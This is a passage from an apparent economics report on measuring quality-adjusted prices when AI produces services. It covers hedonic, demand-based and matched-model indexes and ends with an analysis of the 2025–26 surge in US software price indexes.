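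But there is no set rate for converting score points into dollars. The same answers might show that the share of clients giving at least 8 out of 10 has risen from 50 to 65 percent. An index of that share would set α at 1.30, and the adjusted price would fall by 15.4 percent instead of staying the same. Clients also judge a service against its fee and their expectations. A discount may raise the score even if the service is no better, and the index then counts the price cut twice. If expectations rise with the standard of work, the score may not change. Counts of late deliveries or of errors found afterwards avoid some of these problems. With either measure, the agency needs to ask similar clients the same questions every year about the kind of project whose price it collects. Satisfaction scores seem better suited to checking a price index than to adjusting one.

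### Hedonic regression

The simplest hedonic regression pools the prices of many versions of a service over two periods:

ln pᵢₜ = a + δₜ + Σₖ βₖzᵢₖ + eᵢₜ

Here pᵢₜ is the price of version i in period t, zᵢₖ is the amount of characteristic k in that version, and βₖ is the effect of that characteristic on the log price. The term δₜ, called a time dummy, is zero in the first period. In the second, it is the change in log price that the characteristics don't explain, and e raised to that power is the quality-adjusted price ratio.

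In the contract example, the number of documents checked has risen 30 percent. Let z be the log of that number. The log price has risen by ln 1.10, or 0.095, and z by ln 1.3, or 0.262. If β is 1, so that price rises in proportion to the number of documents, δ is 0.095 − 0.262 = −0.167, which is a 15.4 percent fall in the adjusted price. If β is 0.5, δ is −0.036 and the adjusted price has fallen only 3.5 percent. Checking 30 percent more documents therefore counts as 30 percent more quality only if β is 1. The agency can't estimate β from the two invoices. It needs prices and characteristics for many reviews, preferably with sales so that it can weight them.

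The time-dummy method holds β constant across the two periods, which is a strong assumption when a technology is making one characteristic cheap. Hedonic imputation avoids this assumption by running a separate regression for each period and using it to estimate the unobserved prices. If last year's regression predicts that the fuller review would have cost $130, its price has fallen from $130 to $110, or 15.4 percent. If this year's regression predicts that the basic review would now cost $88, its price has fallen from $100 to $88, or 12 percent. The geometric mean of the two price ratios gives a fall of 13.7 percent. In practice, most researchers use predicted prices even for versions that they observe in both periods ("full imputation"), so that errors in the regression affect every item alike.

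Estimates based on only two periods can be noisy, so an agency may pool data over a longer window, typically about a year, and move the window forward each month. Each new window produces new estimates for all the months in it, including those already published. Agencies rarely revise a consumer price index, so they have to splice the new result onto the old series. Suppose the index was 100 last January and 98 in December, and the new window shows that prices have fallen 1 percent since December but 4 percent since last January. Splicing onto the December figure gives an index of 97.0, while splicing onto the January figure, at the start of the window, gives 96.0. The data do not establish which is right, and the agency faces the same choice every month.

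In *Scanner Data, Product Churn and Quality Adjustment*, Diewert and Shimizu (2026) keep old months by letting the window grow. They applied this method to 24 months of Japanese laptop sales, using a variant that replaces product characteristics with a dummy variable for each product. This variant needs no product descriptions, but a product that sells in only one month has no effect on the index because its dummy variable absorbs its price.

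Statistical agencies apply hedonic methods mostly to goods. According to Ehrlich and colleagues, the US bureau uses them for about 7.5 percent of goods, chiefly clothing and technology. Statistik Austria uses them for books and memory cards. The OECD's *Handbook on Hedonic Indexes and Quality Adjustments in Price Indexes*, written for statistical agencies, gives special attention to information technology products. Researchers have also built hedonic indexes for microprocessors, cloud services and AI models, whose sellers publish specifications. Law firms and consultancies publish very little that a statistician could enter as z.

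### What a hedonic index means

The theory goes back to Sherwin Rosen's 1974 account of markets for products that differ in their characteristics. Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*, set out the buyer's side. Let p(z) be the price schedule, meaning the market price of a service with characteristics z. A client with income m picks the z that maximises V(z) + m − p(z), where V(z) is what the service is worth to that client in money. At the best choice

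V′(z) = p′(z)

The slope of the price schedule at any point therefore equals the value of a little more z to the clients who chose that point. Firms add z until its extra cost equals the same slope. Different clients and firms meet at different points, so the schedule doesn't measure a client's valuation at points that client didn't choose. For example, a client who bought the basic review for $100 when the fuller one cost $130 valued the extra checks at less than $30.

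Ariel Pakes showed in 2003, as Ehrlich and colleagues recount, that the change in the price of last year's characteristics is an upper bound on the change in the cost of living. A client given enough money to buy the same characteristics this year as last year can't be worse off than before, and may do better by choosing something else. In the example, the basic review's imputed price fell 12 percent, so the cost of living for a client who buys nothing else fell by at least 12 percent. The same argument applied to this year's purchases gives a lower bound, here −15.4 percent. The usual compromise is to average the two bounds.

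A Laspeyres index of matched items is also an upper bound, but usually a looser one, because it leaves out versions that have disappeared, which are often the ones whose prices would have fallen most.

The proof assumes that the statistician knows the price schedule, but in practice they estimate it from the characteristics they observe. Pakes also stressed that the coefficients reflect costs and profit margins as well as demand, so they don't measure how much clients value each characteristic. If new competitors drive down the premium for overnight work, the coefficient on speed falls even though clients value speed as much as before. Pakes therefore argued for re-estimating the regression in every period.

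### Characteristics from text and images

Hedonic regression has usually required people to code each product's characteristics by hand. Bajari and colleagues, who all worked at least partly for Amazon during the research, used neural networks instead. Their data cover tens of millions of items of clothing that Amazon sold between 2013 and 2018. The language model BERT turned each item's title and description into a list of numbers, and the image model ResNet-50 did the same for its picture. A third network compressed these lists into 256 numbers per item and used them to predict the item's price in each month.

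The test of the predictions used a fifth of the products, which were excluded from training. A simple regression explained 30 to 45 percent of the variation in price when it used Amazon's catalogue categories, and 55 to 65 percent when it used the numbers derived from the text and images. The full network explained 80 to 90 percent. Adding images to the text improved the predictions very little. Training took less than a day and cost under $500 in computing.

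The resulting index fell 0.98 percent a year using comparisons of each month with the same month a year earlier. It fell 5.27 percent a year using comparisons of each month with the one before, multiplied together. The paper describes the second figure as implausible and attributes it to chain drift, the build-up of small errors when an index compounds many short comparisons. The official consumer price index for clothing fell 0.31 percent a year. Replacing the network with a plain linear model gave broadly similar results, so the choice of chaining affected measured inflation far more than the accuracy of the predictions did.

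With monthly chaining, an index of matched items fell 3.12 percent a year, and the hedonic index fell about two percentage points a year faster, as one would expect if new clothes are better than the ones they replace. The preferred hedonic index fell 0.98 percent a year, but it uses different chaining, so comparing it with the matched-item index doesn't show that quality adjustment raises measured inflation.

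A price index measures changes in prices, and a model that predicts price levels well may still predict changes poorly. Ehrlich and colleagues studied retail data from 2014 to 2018 that included detailed characteristics of memory cards, coffee makers, headphones, boys' jeans and work footwear. Regressions of price levels explained 62 to 72 percent of the variation in levels, but the price changes they implied explained only 5 to 24 percent of the variation in actual changes.

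Ehrlich and colleagues therefore prefer a two-step method devised by Tim Erickson and Pakes. They first regress price levels on characteristics and keep the residual, the part of each price that the characteristics don't explain. An item that costs more than its specification would suggest probably has some quality that the data don't record. They then regress price changes on the characteristics and this residual. The method explained 13 to 50 percent of the variation in price changes. Deliberately leaving out an important characteristic, such as the memory size of memory cards, made little difference to the index. In the appendix to the version that the *American Economic Review* published in June 2026, they report that indexes based on price levels alone move more erratically.

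That robustness would be valuable for professional services, where much of the quality goes unrecorded. But it is limited for new items, which have no earlier price and so no earlier residual. The authors set the missing residual to zero. Two other treatments gave almost the same inflation rates, but new items made up a modest share of sales in any one quarter.

For food, the team had only till descriptions such as "ZR DT LN/LM CF NBP CT", which is a soft drink. Their neural network, trained on these descriptions, explained about 75 percent of the variation in the prices of items it hadn't seen, and nearly 20 percent of the variation in price changes. Old sales catalogues can serve the same purpose. The study summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Cataloging Growth* (2026) used language models on 5.1 million listings from Sears catalogues and found that American goods consumption grew 39-fold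 between 1900 and 1990, compared with 10.3-fold using standard deflators. For the same spending, that gap implies that inflation was about 1.5 percentage points lower a year on average.

All of these studies concern goods, and they rely on descriptions that stay accurate for each item. Amazon, for example, requires a new identifier when the product itself changes. A law firm, however, can change how it reviews contracts without updating its website. Machine-learning hedonics for such services would need engagement letters or itemised invoices, which agencies don't normally collect, rather than marketing text.

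### Inferring quality from what people buy

Demand-based indexes dispense with characteristics altogether and infer quality from market shares. If a new service wins many clients at a given price, it must be giving them something that the old ones didn't. The simplest such index, due to Robert Feenstra, adds one term to an index of matched items:

ln P = ln P_matched + (1/(σ − 1)) × ln(λ₁/λ₀)

λ₁ is the share of this period's spending that goes to services sold in both periods, and λ₀ is the same share of last period's spending. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between versions when relative prices change. (It isn't the price elasticity of demand for the service as a whole.) Suppose new services take 20 percent of spending this year and the ones that vanished had 5 percent last year. Then λ₁/λ₀ is 0.80/0.95 and its log is −0.172. Ehrlich and colleagues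 estimate σ at 5.2 to 7.8 for their five product groups, which would put the adjustment between −4.0 and −2.5 percent. If σ were 2, because clients see law firms as poor substitutes for one another, the adjustment would be −15.8 percent.

A more ambitious version, the CES unified price index or CUPI, also allows the appeal of existing items to change. The authors compared both with hedonic and matched-model indexes. These are the price levels at the end of 2018, with the end of 2014 as 100:

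| Index | Memory cards | Coffee makers | Headphones | Boys' jeans | Work footwear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched Laspeyres | 64 | 80 | 85 | 82 | 92 |
| Matched Törnqvist | 47 | 69 | 61 | 73 | 87 |
| Hedonic Törnqvist | 40 | 67 | 54 | 68 | 86 |
| Feenstra | 47 | 69 | 58 | 75 | 86 |
| CUPI | 39 | 62 | 33 | 18 | 78 |

Moving from Laspeyres to Törnqvist weights lowers the index in every group, often by more than the hedonic adjustment does. An agency with up-to-date spending data could therefore remove much of the overstatement without measuring quality. The hedonic adjustment then subtracts another 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points a year, with the largest effect for memory cards.

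The CUPI implies that boys' jeans became 82 percent cheaper in four years, which is hard to believe. The result depends heavily on how the statistician decides which items count as continuing. Ehrlich and colleagues also trace much of the problem to items with tiny sales, such as the last few pairs on a clearance rack. These items are cheap but sell little, and the formula counts this as a fall in their appeal to buyers, when in fact most shops had run out. They recommend the hedonic Törnqvist index for official use and keep Feenstra's index as a benchmark.

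Neither demand-based index is among the US bureau's options for replacing an item. To use one for services, an agency would need an estimate of σ and each supplier's sales by type of service in both periods. The authors say utilities, telecommunications, transport and health care already produce such electronic records. In legal or accounting work, many clients stay with the same firm for years, so a much better service from a new supplier might start with 1 percent of the market. That small share would make its quality appear low in the index.

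## Where quality adjustment fails when AI produces the service

The methods described so far work only if the agency notices that a service has changed and can observe some sign of how much better or worse it has become. When AI produces the service, one or both of these conditions often fail. The table gives the usual effect on measured price growth, where "too high" means the index overstates inflation.

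| What happens | Measured price growth is usually |
|---|---|
| The service improves under the same name | Too high |
| Quality that nobody records improves | Too high |
| Results become more reliable but average quality doesn't change | Too high |
| Suppliers cut quality that buyers can't see | Too low |
| Buyers take over the checking | Too low at first, then too high as checking gets quicker |
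| A cheaper AI supplier replaces a human one | Too high |
| Buyers do the work themselves with AI | Too high as a measure of living costs |
| Suppliers sell below cost | Right for buyers, misleading about technology |
| Buyers lose a human provider they valued | Too low |

### Better service under the same name

A software supplier can replace the model behind a subscription while keeping the same name and fee. The price collector then finds the same item at the same price, so statisticians don't apply any of the methods for replaced items. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) note in *Making AI Count* that many AI systems also improve through use, feedback and further training without a matching change in price. If a $30 subscription does 25 percent more useful work than it did a year ago, its quality-adjusted price has fallen 20 percent, but the index shows no change.

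Microsoft publishes one price for the basic Microsoft 365 subscription and another for its AI assistant, Copilot, so a statistician can track the premium for AI from month to month. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) recommend doing so in *Is Software Eating the World?*, but concede that the premium doesn't reflect how much Copilot has improved since its launch in late 2023, and that nobody has adequate data to adjust for the improvement.

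The index can be too low if a supplier quietly reduces what subscribers get for the same fee. Allowing a third fewer requests, for example, raises the price per request by 50 percent. The index can be too high when a publisher adds AI features and raises its fee, and the agency counts the whole increase as inflation. This is one possible explanation for the 2026 surge in US consumer software prices.

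If a price stays flat for a year while the supplier's release notes list several new models, the statistical agency should suspect that it has missed a change in quality. The agency can include the model version and usage limits in the item's description, so that a change in either counts as a new item. It can then run the same test jobs through the old and new versions to estimate α, the ratio of their quality. This is feasible for software the agency can buy, but if a law firm changes the model its staff use, the agency would need samples of the firm's finished work.

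### Characteristics that nobody records

Suppose the price of a contract review depends on a recorded characteristic z and an unrecorded one u:

ln p = a + δ + βz + γu

If the regression omits u, and u is unrelated to z, the estimated time effect is δ + γΔu, where Δu is the average improvement in u. If fees haven't changed but reviews have become more accurate, and the market values the extra accuracy at 15 percent, the true δ is −0.140, a fall of 13 percent. But γΔu is +0.140, so the estimated time effect is zero.

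Coyle and Poquiz expect AI services to be prone to this error. Hedonic methods have worked best for goods such as cars, whose characteristics are visible and fairly stable, while improvements in AI services are intangible and change quickly.

An agency can also err in the other direction by adjusting for whatever is easiest to count. Conversable Economist (2026) reports that US AI capacity grew by more than 200 percent a year when measured in computing power, and by more than 2,000 percent after allowing for more efficient algorithms. Marginal Revolution summarises an estimate by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey that puts quality-adjusted growth at roughly 2,600 percent. None of these figures measures what users would pay for the extra capacity.

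Users may also notice an improvement without being willing to pay for it. Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, had 117 people rate responses from four unnamed language models and bid for access to the models. Honest bidding was the best strategy because a bid determined whether a participant bought access but not the price. Participants consistently preferred some styles to others, yet their ratings of aesthetic quality didn't predict their bids. The sample was too small to rule out a modest premium, but the result is a reason not to treat a rise in user ratings as an equal rise in quality.

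One warning sign is that the index moves a lot when the statistician adds or drops a characteristic. Another is that new versions sell well at prices far above the regression's predictions, which suggests that buyers see something missing from the data. Re-estimating the regression every period helps, as does the two-step method of Erickson and Pakes, except for new suppliers. For those, the agency would do better to publish a range based on several plausible sets of characteristics.

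### The same request gives different results

A language model can review a contract well one day and badly the next, so an estimate of quality based on a few test jobs will contain a lot of random error. Suppose a statistical agency runs 50 new jobs each month and the model completes 80 percent of them correctly. The standard error of the difference between two months is 8 percentage points, so the adjusted price could easily move 10 percent when nothing has changed. With 2,000 jobs a month, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points.

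More tests don't solve the problem if the agency looks only at the average. Two AI contract reviewers can both average 90 out of 100, even though one loses ten points on every contract for clumsy wording and the other is perfect on nine contracts and useless on the tenth. Most clients would pay more for the first, because they can't tell in advance which contract the second will fail on. If a supplier moves from the second pattern to the first at the same fee, the quality-adjusted price has fallen, but an index based on average scores doesn't change.

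Price index compilers can check whether an AI service's quality varies by giving it identical jobs repeatedly and comparing the results. If the results differ widely, or if the quality-adjusted index fluctuates while list prices are flat, compilers need to repeat each job more times and should record the rate of serious failures separately from the average score.

Prices can vary between requests too. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of an airline that sets fares according to a customer's browsing history, so the flight has no single price. They suggest collecting logs of the prices individual customers paid. Without such logs, a price collector who always makes the same anonymous request may track a price that few people pay.

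### Buyers who can't judge what they bought

A client may not discover that a contract review missed a serious problem until there is a dispute, perhaps years later. Suppose a firm replaces most of its lawyers' checks with AI and cuts its fee from $100 to $60. The chance of an oversight rises from 1 to 3 percent, and each oversight costs the client $2,000. The expected loss per contract therefore rises from $20 to $60, and the full expected cost stays at $120, but a price index that doesn't account for the added risk falls 40 percent.

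Methods based on market behaviour can't detect changes in accuracy that clients can't observe. Clients won't pay more for accuracy they can't observe, so a hedonic regression will find that it has little effect on price. Market shares and satisfaction scores also reflect what clients believe about quality. When AI makes reviews more accurate and clients don't realise it, the bias runs the other way and the index is too high.

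Negligence claims, complaints to regulators and liability insurance premiums can reveal the problem if they rise while fees fall and clients remain satisfied, but these signs all appear late. A quicker check is to plant known errors in sample contracts and count how many each supplier finds. The agency would still have to put a money value on a missed error, because no market price provides one, and it should disclose how much the index depends on that value.

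### Checking moves to the buyer

Suppose a company used to pay a translator $200 for a document that was ready to publish. It now pays an AI service $40 for a draft, and an employee spends two hours checking it at $50 an hour. A price index based on the invoice falls 80 percent, but the full cost falls only 30 percent, to $140. A year later, the AI makes fewer mistakes and the check takes half an hour. The fee is still $40, so the index doesn't change, but the full cost falls another 54 percent, to $65. The index falls too much when the company switches to AI and too little over the following year.

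A producer price index excludes the client's staff time by design, but it should still treat a draft as a lesser service than a finished translation. If checking the draft costs $100, the draft would have been worth about $100 when the finished text sold for $200. On that basis, the adjusted price fell 60 percent in the first year instead of 80.

Bontadini and colleagues propose a related adjustment for AI agents, which suppliers increasingly sell by the task or conversation. They would divide the price of a task by the share of tasks the agent completes without human intervention. If that share rises from 50 to 75 percent while the fee stays the same, the adjusted price falls by a third. This is a reasonable start, but it treats a task that needs one correction as a complete failure and leaves out the time buyers spend checking answers that turn out to be correct.

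Some of the shift should be visible in contracts, for example when a supplier drops its guarantee of accuracy or tells clients to verify the output. Clients' fees to outside suppliers would also fall faster than the hours their own staff spend on the work. Agencies mostly survey sellers, who don't know how long buyers take to turn what they receive into something usable, so the most direct remedy is to ask a sample of buyers.

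### A cheaper AI supplier replaces a human one

As the contract review example showed, price indexes can miss savings when a client moves between industries. A single index can miss savings in the same way. Suppose clients need 100 translations a year. A human translator always charges $200 each. An AI supplier enters in the second year at $50 each and never changes its price.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
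|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations at $200 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| AI translations at $50 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Total spending | $20,000 | $14,000 | $8,000 |
| Index that links in the AI supplier | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Index if AI work is worth 60% of human work | 100 | 83 | 59 |
| Index if the two are equally good | 100 | 70 | 40 |

The linked index never falls, whatever weights the agency uses, because each supplier's price equals that supplier's earlier price in every comparison. National accountants who deflate spending with this index will report that the quantity of translation fell by 60 percent, although clients received 100 translations every year.

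Linking assumes that an AI translation is worth a quarter of a human one, since $50 is a quarter of $200. If that were true for every client, nobody would gain by switching. The clients who did switch presumably value the AI version at more than a quarter of the human version, so the linked index is too high for them, provided they can judge what they are getting. The bottom row gives a lower bound unless the AI's work is better than the translator's. The correct index is somewhere between 40 and 100, a range too wide to be much use without evidence on quality.

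Feenstra's demand-based adjustment narrows the range, but the result depends on when the agency applies it. With an elasticity of substitution of 5, an index chained year by year falls 4 percent, all in the second year, while comparing the third year directly with the first gives a fall of 16 percent. The chained index uses only the AI supplier's market share in the supplier's first year and treats later growth in that share as a change in taste. Agencies that use this method for AI suppliers should probably wait several years before finalizing the adjustment.

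Retail statisticians call this problem outlet substitution bias, which arises when shoppers move to discount stores. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a similar shift on an online marketplace for images. According to Stanford GSB, after AI-generated images arrived, the total number of images for sale rose sharply, the number of human-made images fell dramatically, and buyers tended to choose the AI images. An index that followed only the existing human-made images would omit whatever buyers gained by switching.

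A compiler can suspect this bias when established suppliers lose revenue at unchanged prices, or when deflated output falls while a physical count of the work holds steady. The best remedy is to give both suppliers the same documents and have experts grade the results without knowing who produced them. The grades can then be used to estimate α without relying on the price gap. Collecting prices from buyers would also help, because a buyer can report what the same job cost before and after switching suppliers.

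### Households and firms do the work themselves

Some clients will do the work themselves with AI instead of switching to another supplier. A household that paid an accountant $200 for a tax return might now prepare it with a chatbot in two hours. If the household values its time at $25 an hour and $5 of its chatbot subscription goes toward the task, the return costs $55, a fall of 73 percent, even though neither the accountant's fee nor the subscription price has changed. At $100 an hour it would cost $205, so the saving depends heavily on how the household values its time.

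Measured prices can even rise when households use AI to produce a service themselves. If an accountant's clients with simple returns leave to prepare their own, the average fee rises, and so does a unit value index, although no fee has changed. Pricing simple and complicated returns separately removes this error, but the index still omits what the households that left have saved.

An index of market prices should exclude work that nobody sells, but it is biased when used to measure the cost of getting a tax return done. Coyle and Poquiz describe the general problem as production moving across the boundary between market and household, so that recorded output can fall while people are better off. They take the term "output-saving technical change" from Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura. The same can happen in firms when a legal department drafts contracts it used to outsource, except that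 the cost then appears in the company's wage bill.

Compilers should check whether paid transactions are falling while the underlying activity isn't, for instance if accountants prepare fewer returns but taxpayers file as many as before. If so, they should add a supplementary index that covers the whole task, whoever does it, using time-use surveys. It shouldn't replace the market index, because it relies on an assumed value for unpaid time.

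### Prices below cost

AI suppliers sometimes charge less than their costs to win customers. A consumer price index should use the subsidised price, because that is what buyers pay. But the index is misleading when researchers use it to infer how fast the technology is improving. Suppose a supplier's cost per job falls from $10 to $8, while it raises its price from $4 to $8 because investors want it to stop losing money. The price has doubled even though the job takes fewer resources.

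Bontadini and colleagues faced this choice when they assembled prices for 21 releases of leading AI models. They excluded the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model from their trend because they regarded its launch price of $1.37 per million tokens as a strategy for entering the market. Excluding such prices may be sensible when estimating the underlying trend in costs, but it would be a mistake as a rule for a price index, since customers could buy at that price.

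Linking makes introductory offers a bigger problem, because the agency records no fall when the supplier enters but does record the later increase. In the translation example, suppose the AI supplier enters at $25 and raises its price to $50 in the third year. It had 7.7 percent of spending in the second year, so doubling its price raises a Laspeyres index from 100 to 107.7, even though the average cost of a translation has fallen from $200 to $80.

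Large losses at the supplier, or a sudden price increase with no change in the product, can indicate that a service was being sold below cost. The statistical agency should keep the actual price in the main index, mark introductory offers, and compare the entrant with the supplier it displaced before linking it into the index. Anyone interested in the technology needs a separate series for the supplier's costs, which few AI companies publish in detail.

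### Whether a human did the work

Some buyers may care whether a human performed a service even if they can't distinguish the results. Having a human provider is then a characteristic they will pay for, like speed or accuracy. If an AI tutor replaces a human one at half the fee and the statistical agency treats the lessons as identical, it records a 50 percent fall in price. Part of that difference may be what parents were paying to have a human tutor.

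Imas's *What will be scarce?* argues that demand for human involvement will grow as AI makes other things cheap, and cites two sets of experiments. In the first, with Graelin Mandel, people bid for physical art prints described as involving more or less AI. They valued human-made prints 44 percent more when the print was the only copy rather than one of many, but AI-generated prints only 21 percent more. Imas infers that people see anything made with AI as easy to reproduce, however few copies the seller promises. In the second, with Kristof Madarasz, participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of people would be unable to get it. Imas and Madarasz published their theory of this preference in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2023.

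The 44 and 21 percent are premiums for exclusivity, and it would be wrong to enter either in a price index as the value of human work. A hedonic regression would need three terms:

ln p = a + b₁H + b₂X + b₃HX

Here H is 1 for a human-made print and 0 otherwise, and X is 1 if there is only one copy and 0 otherwise. The results imply that b₂ is ln 1.21, or 0.191, and b₃ is ln 1.44 − ln 1.21, or 0.174. Exclusivity therefore multiplies the value of a human-made print by a factor 19 percent larger than the factor for an AI-generated one. The 21 and 44 percent increases can't be used to estimate b₁, the premium for human work when there are many copies. That case is probably the closest to a standard tax return or contract review.

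Evidence on b₁ is mixed. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which people rated creative work lower when they believed a machine had made it, even when they said they couldn't tell the difference. ProMarket summarises research by Jana Friedrichsen, Julia Schwarz and Michel Clement in which listeners' preference for AI music shifted once they learned its origin.

Ratings don't always predict spending, however. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, told 654 participants that a short story was by either a human or an AI. The AI label lowered their assessment of the story but not the money or effort they would give to finish it. In *Creative destruction* (2026), consumers in an experimental market preferred games designed by AI even when told very clearly that no human had been involved. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*,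 found that replacing a news photograph with an AI image had little effect on demand for the outlet's newsletter among 2,870 British adults.

All these experiments concern objects or media. Imas extends the argument to teachers, nurses and therapists. Human presence plausibly matters more in those services, but experiments with art prints can't establish that. An agency should record whether a human performed the service and whether the seller told the buyer. If human and AI versions of equal measured performance continue to sell side by side at different prices, buyers are probably paying for the human, and the price gap is a better basis for adjustment than opinion surveys. Without such a gap, adding a premium for human work would make the index too high when AI replaces human providers.

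### Does discontinuous progress rule out hedonic methods?

Bontadini and colleagues argue that hedonic methods suit AI poorly. The methods need a stable set of measurable characteristics, whereas AI often advances in jumps that come from a new design or greater scale.

A jump in quality does little harm on its own if buyers were already paying for the characteristic that improved and the data cover the relevant range. Pakes's 2003 paper on hedonic indexes used personal computers, which improved very quickly, as its application. Quality adjustment becomes harder when a new service lies far outside the range of the old ones. Suppose last year's contract reviews covered up to 20 documents and an AI review now covers 200. The new review is worth ten times the largest old one if price rises in proportion to the number of documents, but 3.2 times as much if price rises with the square root of that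 number. Both assumptions may fit data on reviews of 5 to 20 documents about equally well.

An ability that no earlier version had is even harder to adjust for, because last year's regression has no coefficient for it. The sample is also small, and 21 model releases over three years are too few to estimate many coefficients. The objection is therefore largely right for the most advanced AI models, although new abilities and small samples are bigger problems than discontinuity.

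Bontadini and colleagues instead divide the price of a token by a capability score. In logarithms, this is still a hedonic adjustment, with one characteristic and a coefficient fixed at 1. Fixing the coefficient avoids estimating it from very little data, but assumes that a 10 percent higher score is worth 10 percent more to buyers. The method also misses any breakthrough that doesn't raise the score, and the score can rise without a matching gain in capability if the test questions were in a model's training data.

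Carol Corrado, one of the paper's authors, had been more optimistic about software seven months earlier. In *Review of "Making AI Count"*, Corrado (2025) suggested that adding AI to established products could be an opportunity for hedonic indexes, since researchers have methods for markets with many differentiated products. The two views are compatible. Office software comes in many versions, with and without AI features, so researchers can compare prices to see what buyers pay for each feature. They can't do that with a handful of new models whose abilities are unfamiliar.

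### When competition makes the adjustment

A matched-model index can sometimes give the correct quality-adjusted price change without measuring quality. Suppose a rival to the firm selling the $100 contract review offers one that is 30 percent better for $110. If clients can compare the two and switch easily, the first firm has to cut its price to $84.62 to keep its customers, because at that price both reviews cost the same per unit of quality. The index is based on the price of the old review, so it falls by 15.4 percent, which equals the quality-adjusted change.

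A matched index can capture a quality improvement only if the old version stays on sale after the new one arrives and its price can change. Cloud software and access to AI models can meet this condition when suppliers list several versions at once. A subscription doesn't meet it if the supplier replaces the model overnight, because there is no older version left to mark down. Professional firms may not meet it either. A law firm with loyal clients can keep charging $100 and lose only new business, so the matched index stays flat.

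The adjustment can also overstate the fall in prices. Bontadini and colleagues classify six of their 21 releases, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, as launching well above the later market price, before competition reduced margins, and give them a quarter of the normal weight. If an agency links in a model at its launch price and the supplier later cuts it, the index includes the cut but not the high starting price, as happened with linked indexes for Austrian laptops.

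Competition is not always enough in markets for goods either. In every product group in Ehrlich and colleagues' retail data, the hedonic index fell faster than a matched index with the same weights. Compilers can test a particular service by tracking the old version's price for several months after a better one appears. If the price of the old review falls towards $85, the matched index is capturing the improvement. If it stays at $100 while sales of the old review collapse, the agency needs a direct estimate of quality.

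## Diagnosing a faulty index: US consumer software prices in 2025 and 2026

For 25 years, the official US price index for "computer software and accessories" fell by about 5 percent a year. Between November 2025 and March 2026 it rose 20 percent, an annualised rate of 73 percent. In a Federal Reserve research note, *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) try to work out how much of the rise was real. They suspect that the index tracks the wrong products, handles subscriptions badly and omits quality improvements.

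The category makes up only 1.2 percent of the core PCE basket, which excludes food and energy. An item's contribution to inflation is roughly its weight times its log price change, here 0.012 × ln 1.731, or 0.66 percentage points. Core PCE inflation over those four months was 4.38 percent at an annual rate, so the category accounted for about a seventh of it. In core goods, where software has a weight of 5.1 percent, it accounted for 2.8 of the 5.5 percentage points of inflation.

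An annualised rate over four months depends heavily on the starting month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) didn't collect prices in October 2025 because government funding had lapsed, so November was the first reading after a gap, and it was low. BLS later reported a 21.2 percent rise over the year to July 2026, which, combined with the monthly changes, shows that the index fell between 6 and 7 percent from July to November 2025. Measuring from July instead of November gives a rise of 12 percent to March 2026, or 19 percent annualised. Barbarino and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is smaller over 12 months, with software adding only 0.1 percentage points to core PCE inflation.

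### One price index for two baskets

BLS compiles the CPI, while the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the national accounts, including the PCE price index. Until September 2026, BEA applied the CPI series for software and accessories unchanged to its own category of the same name. The two categories have different contents and very different weights.

| | CPI | PCE price index |
|---|---|---|
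| Share of core basket | 0.035% | 1.2% |
| Source of weights | Survey of households, 2024 | Census of businesses, 2017 |
| Software and apps | 89% | 84% |
| Data processing and hosting | 0% | 16% |
| Flash drives and blank discs | 11% | 0% |

The word "accessories" is misleading, since BLS puts hard drives, mice and printers in a separate index for computers.

Consumer software's weight in the PCE index is 34 times its weight in the CPI. In the household survey, Americans reported spending about $35 per household on the whole category in 2024. BEA's figure for 2017 was $94.7 billion, or about $750 for each of roughly 126 million households. Both figures could be wrong. Goldman Sachs economist Manuel Abecasis has suggested that the PCE weight is too high because businesses may count software that people buy for work as sales to consumers. People answering the survey may also forget subscriptions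 that renew automatically.

BLS designs its sample for the CPI, where even a 73 percent rise in this category adds only 0.02 points to core inflation, so it has little reason to collect many prices for the category. For October 2026, BLS put the standard error of the category's monthly change at 1.27 percentage points. At the PCE weight, an error of that size would move core PCE inflation by about 0.18 points at an annual rate.

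### How much did flash drives matter?

Flash drives use the same kind of memory chip as the storage in AI data centres, and world prices for these chips more than doubled in a year. Barbarino and colleagues found in online shops that the prices of the 20 best-selling flash drives had risen 69 percent since November, after little change in the previous year. Blank DVD prices had fallen 1 percent, CD prices hadn't changed and Blu-ray disc prices had risen 10 percent. They weight the four products equally and calculate an average rise of 19.5 percent, or 70.6 percent annualised.

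BLS doesn't publish the weight of these products within the category. The household survey suggests 11 percent. Barbarino and colleagues estimate it by regressing the CPI series on producer prices for software and storage, which gives 30 percent for the period since January 2024. The regression uses non-overlapping four-month changes, so that period contains only about seven observations. They nevertheless use 30 percent in their main calculation. Storage then contributes 0.3 × 70.6, or about 21 points, and subtracting this from 73 leaves 52 percent. They conclude that the mismatch between the baskets explains about a quarter of the category's contribution to inflation.

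This step is wrong on their own figures. If software has a weight of 0.7 and contributes 52 points, its price rose by 52/0.7, or 74.3 percent, so an index of software alone would have risen slightly faster than the published one. The 52 percent figure leaves out the storage products' contribution but keeps their 30 percent weight, which amounts to replacing them with a product whose price never changed, and BEA's category contains no such product.

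The mismatch may still matter, because the 19.5 percent average is doubtful. It gives three quarters of the weight to discs, which few people still buy. Suppose instead that all the spending it covers is on flash drives. With a weight of 11 percent of the category, they would account for 7.6 points of its 20 percent rise over four months, and software prices would have risen 14 percent. With a weight of 30 percent, flash drives would account for the entire rise, and software prices would have fallen slightly. So before any adjustment for quality, the four-month change in software prices could be from about −1 to +20 percent. BLS could narrow this range considerably by releasing the weights.

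The authors don't adjust for hosting, the other part of the mismatch. They report that producer prices for data processing and hosting have risen about 1.9 percent a year since the pandemic. If 16 percent of the PCE category had followed that trend and the rest had followed the published index, the category would have risen 59 percent instead of 73 percent.

### Subscriptions

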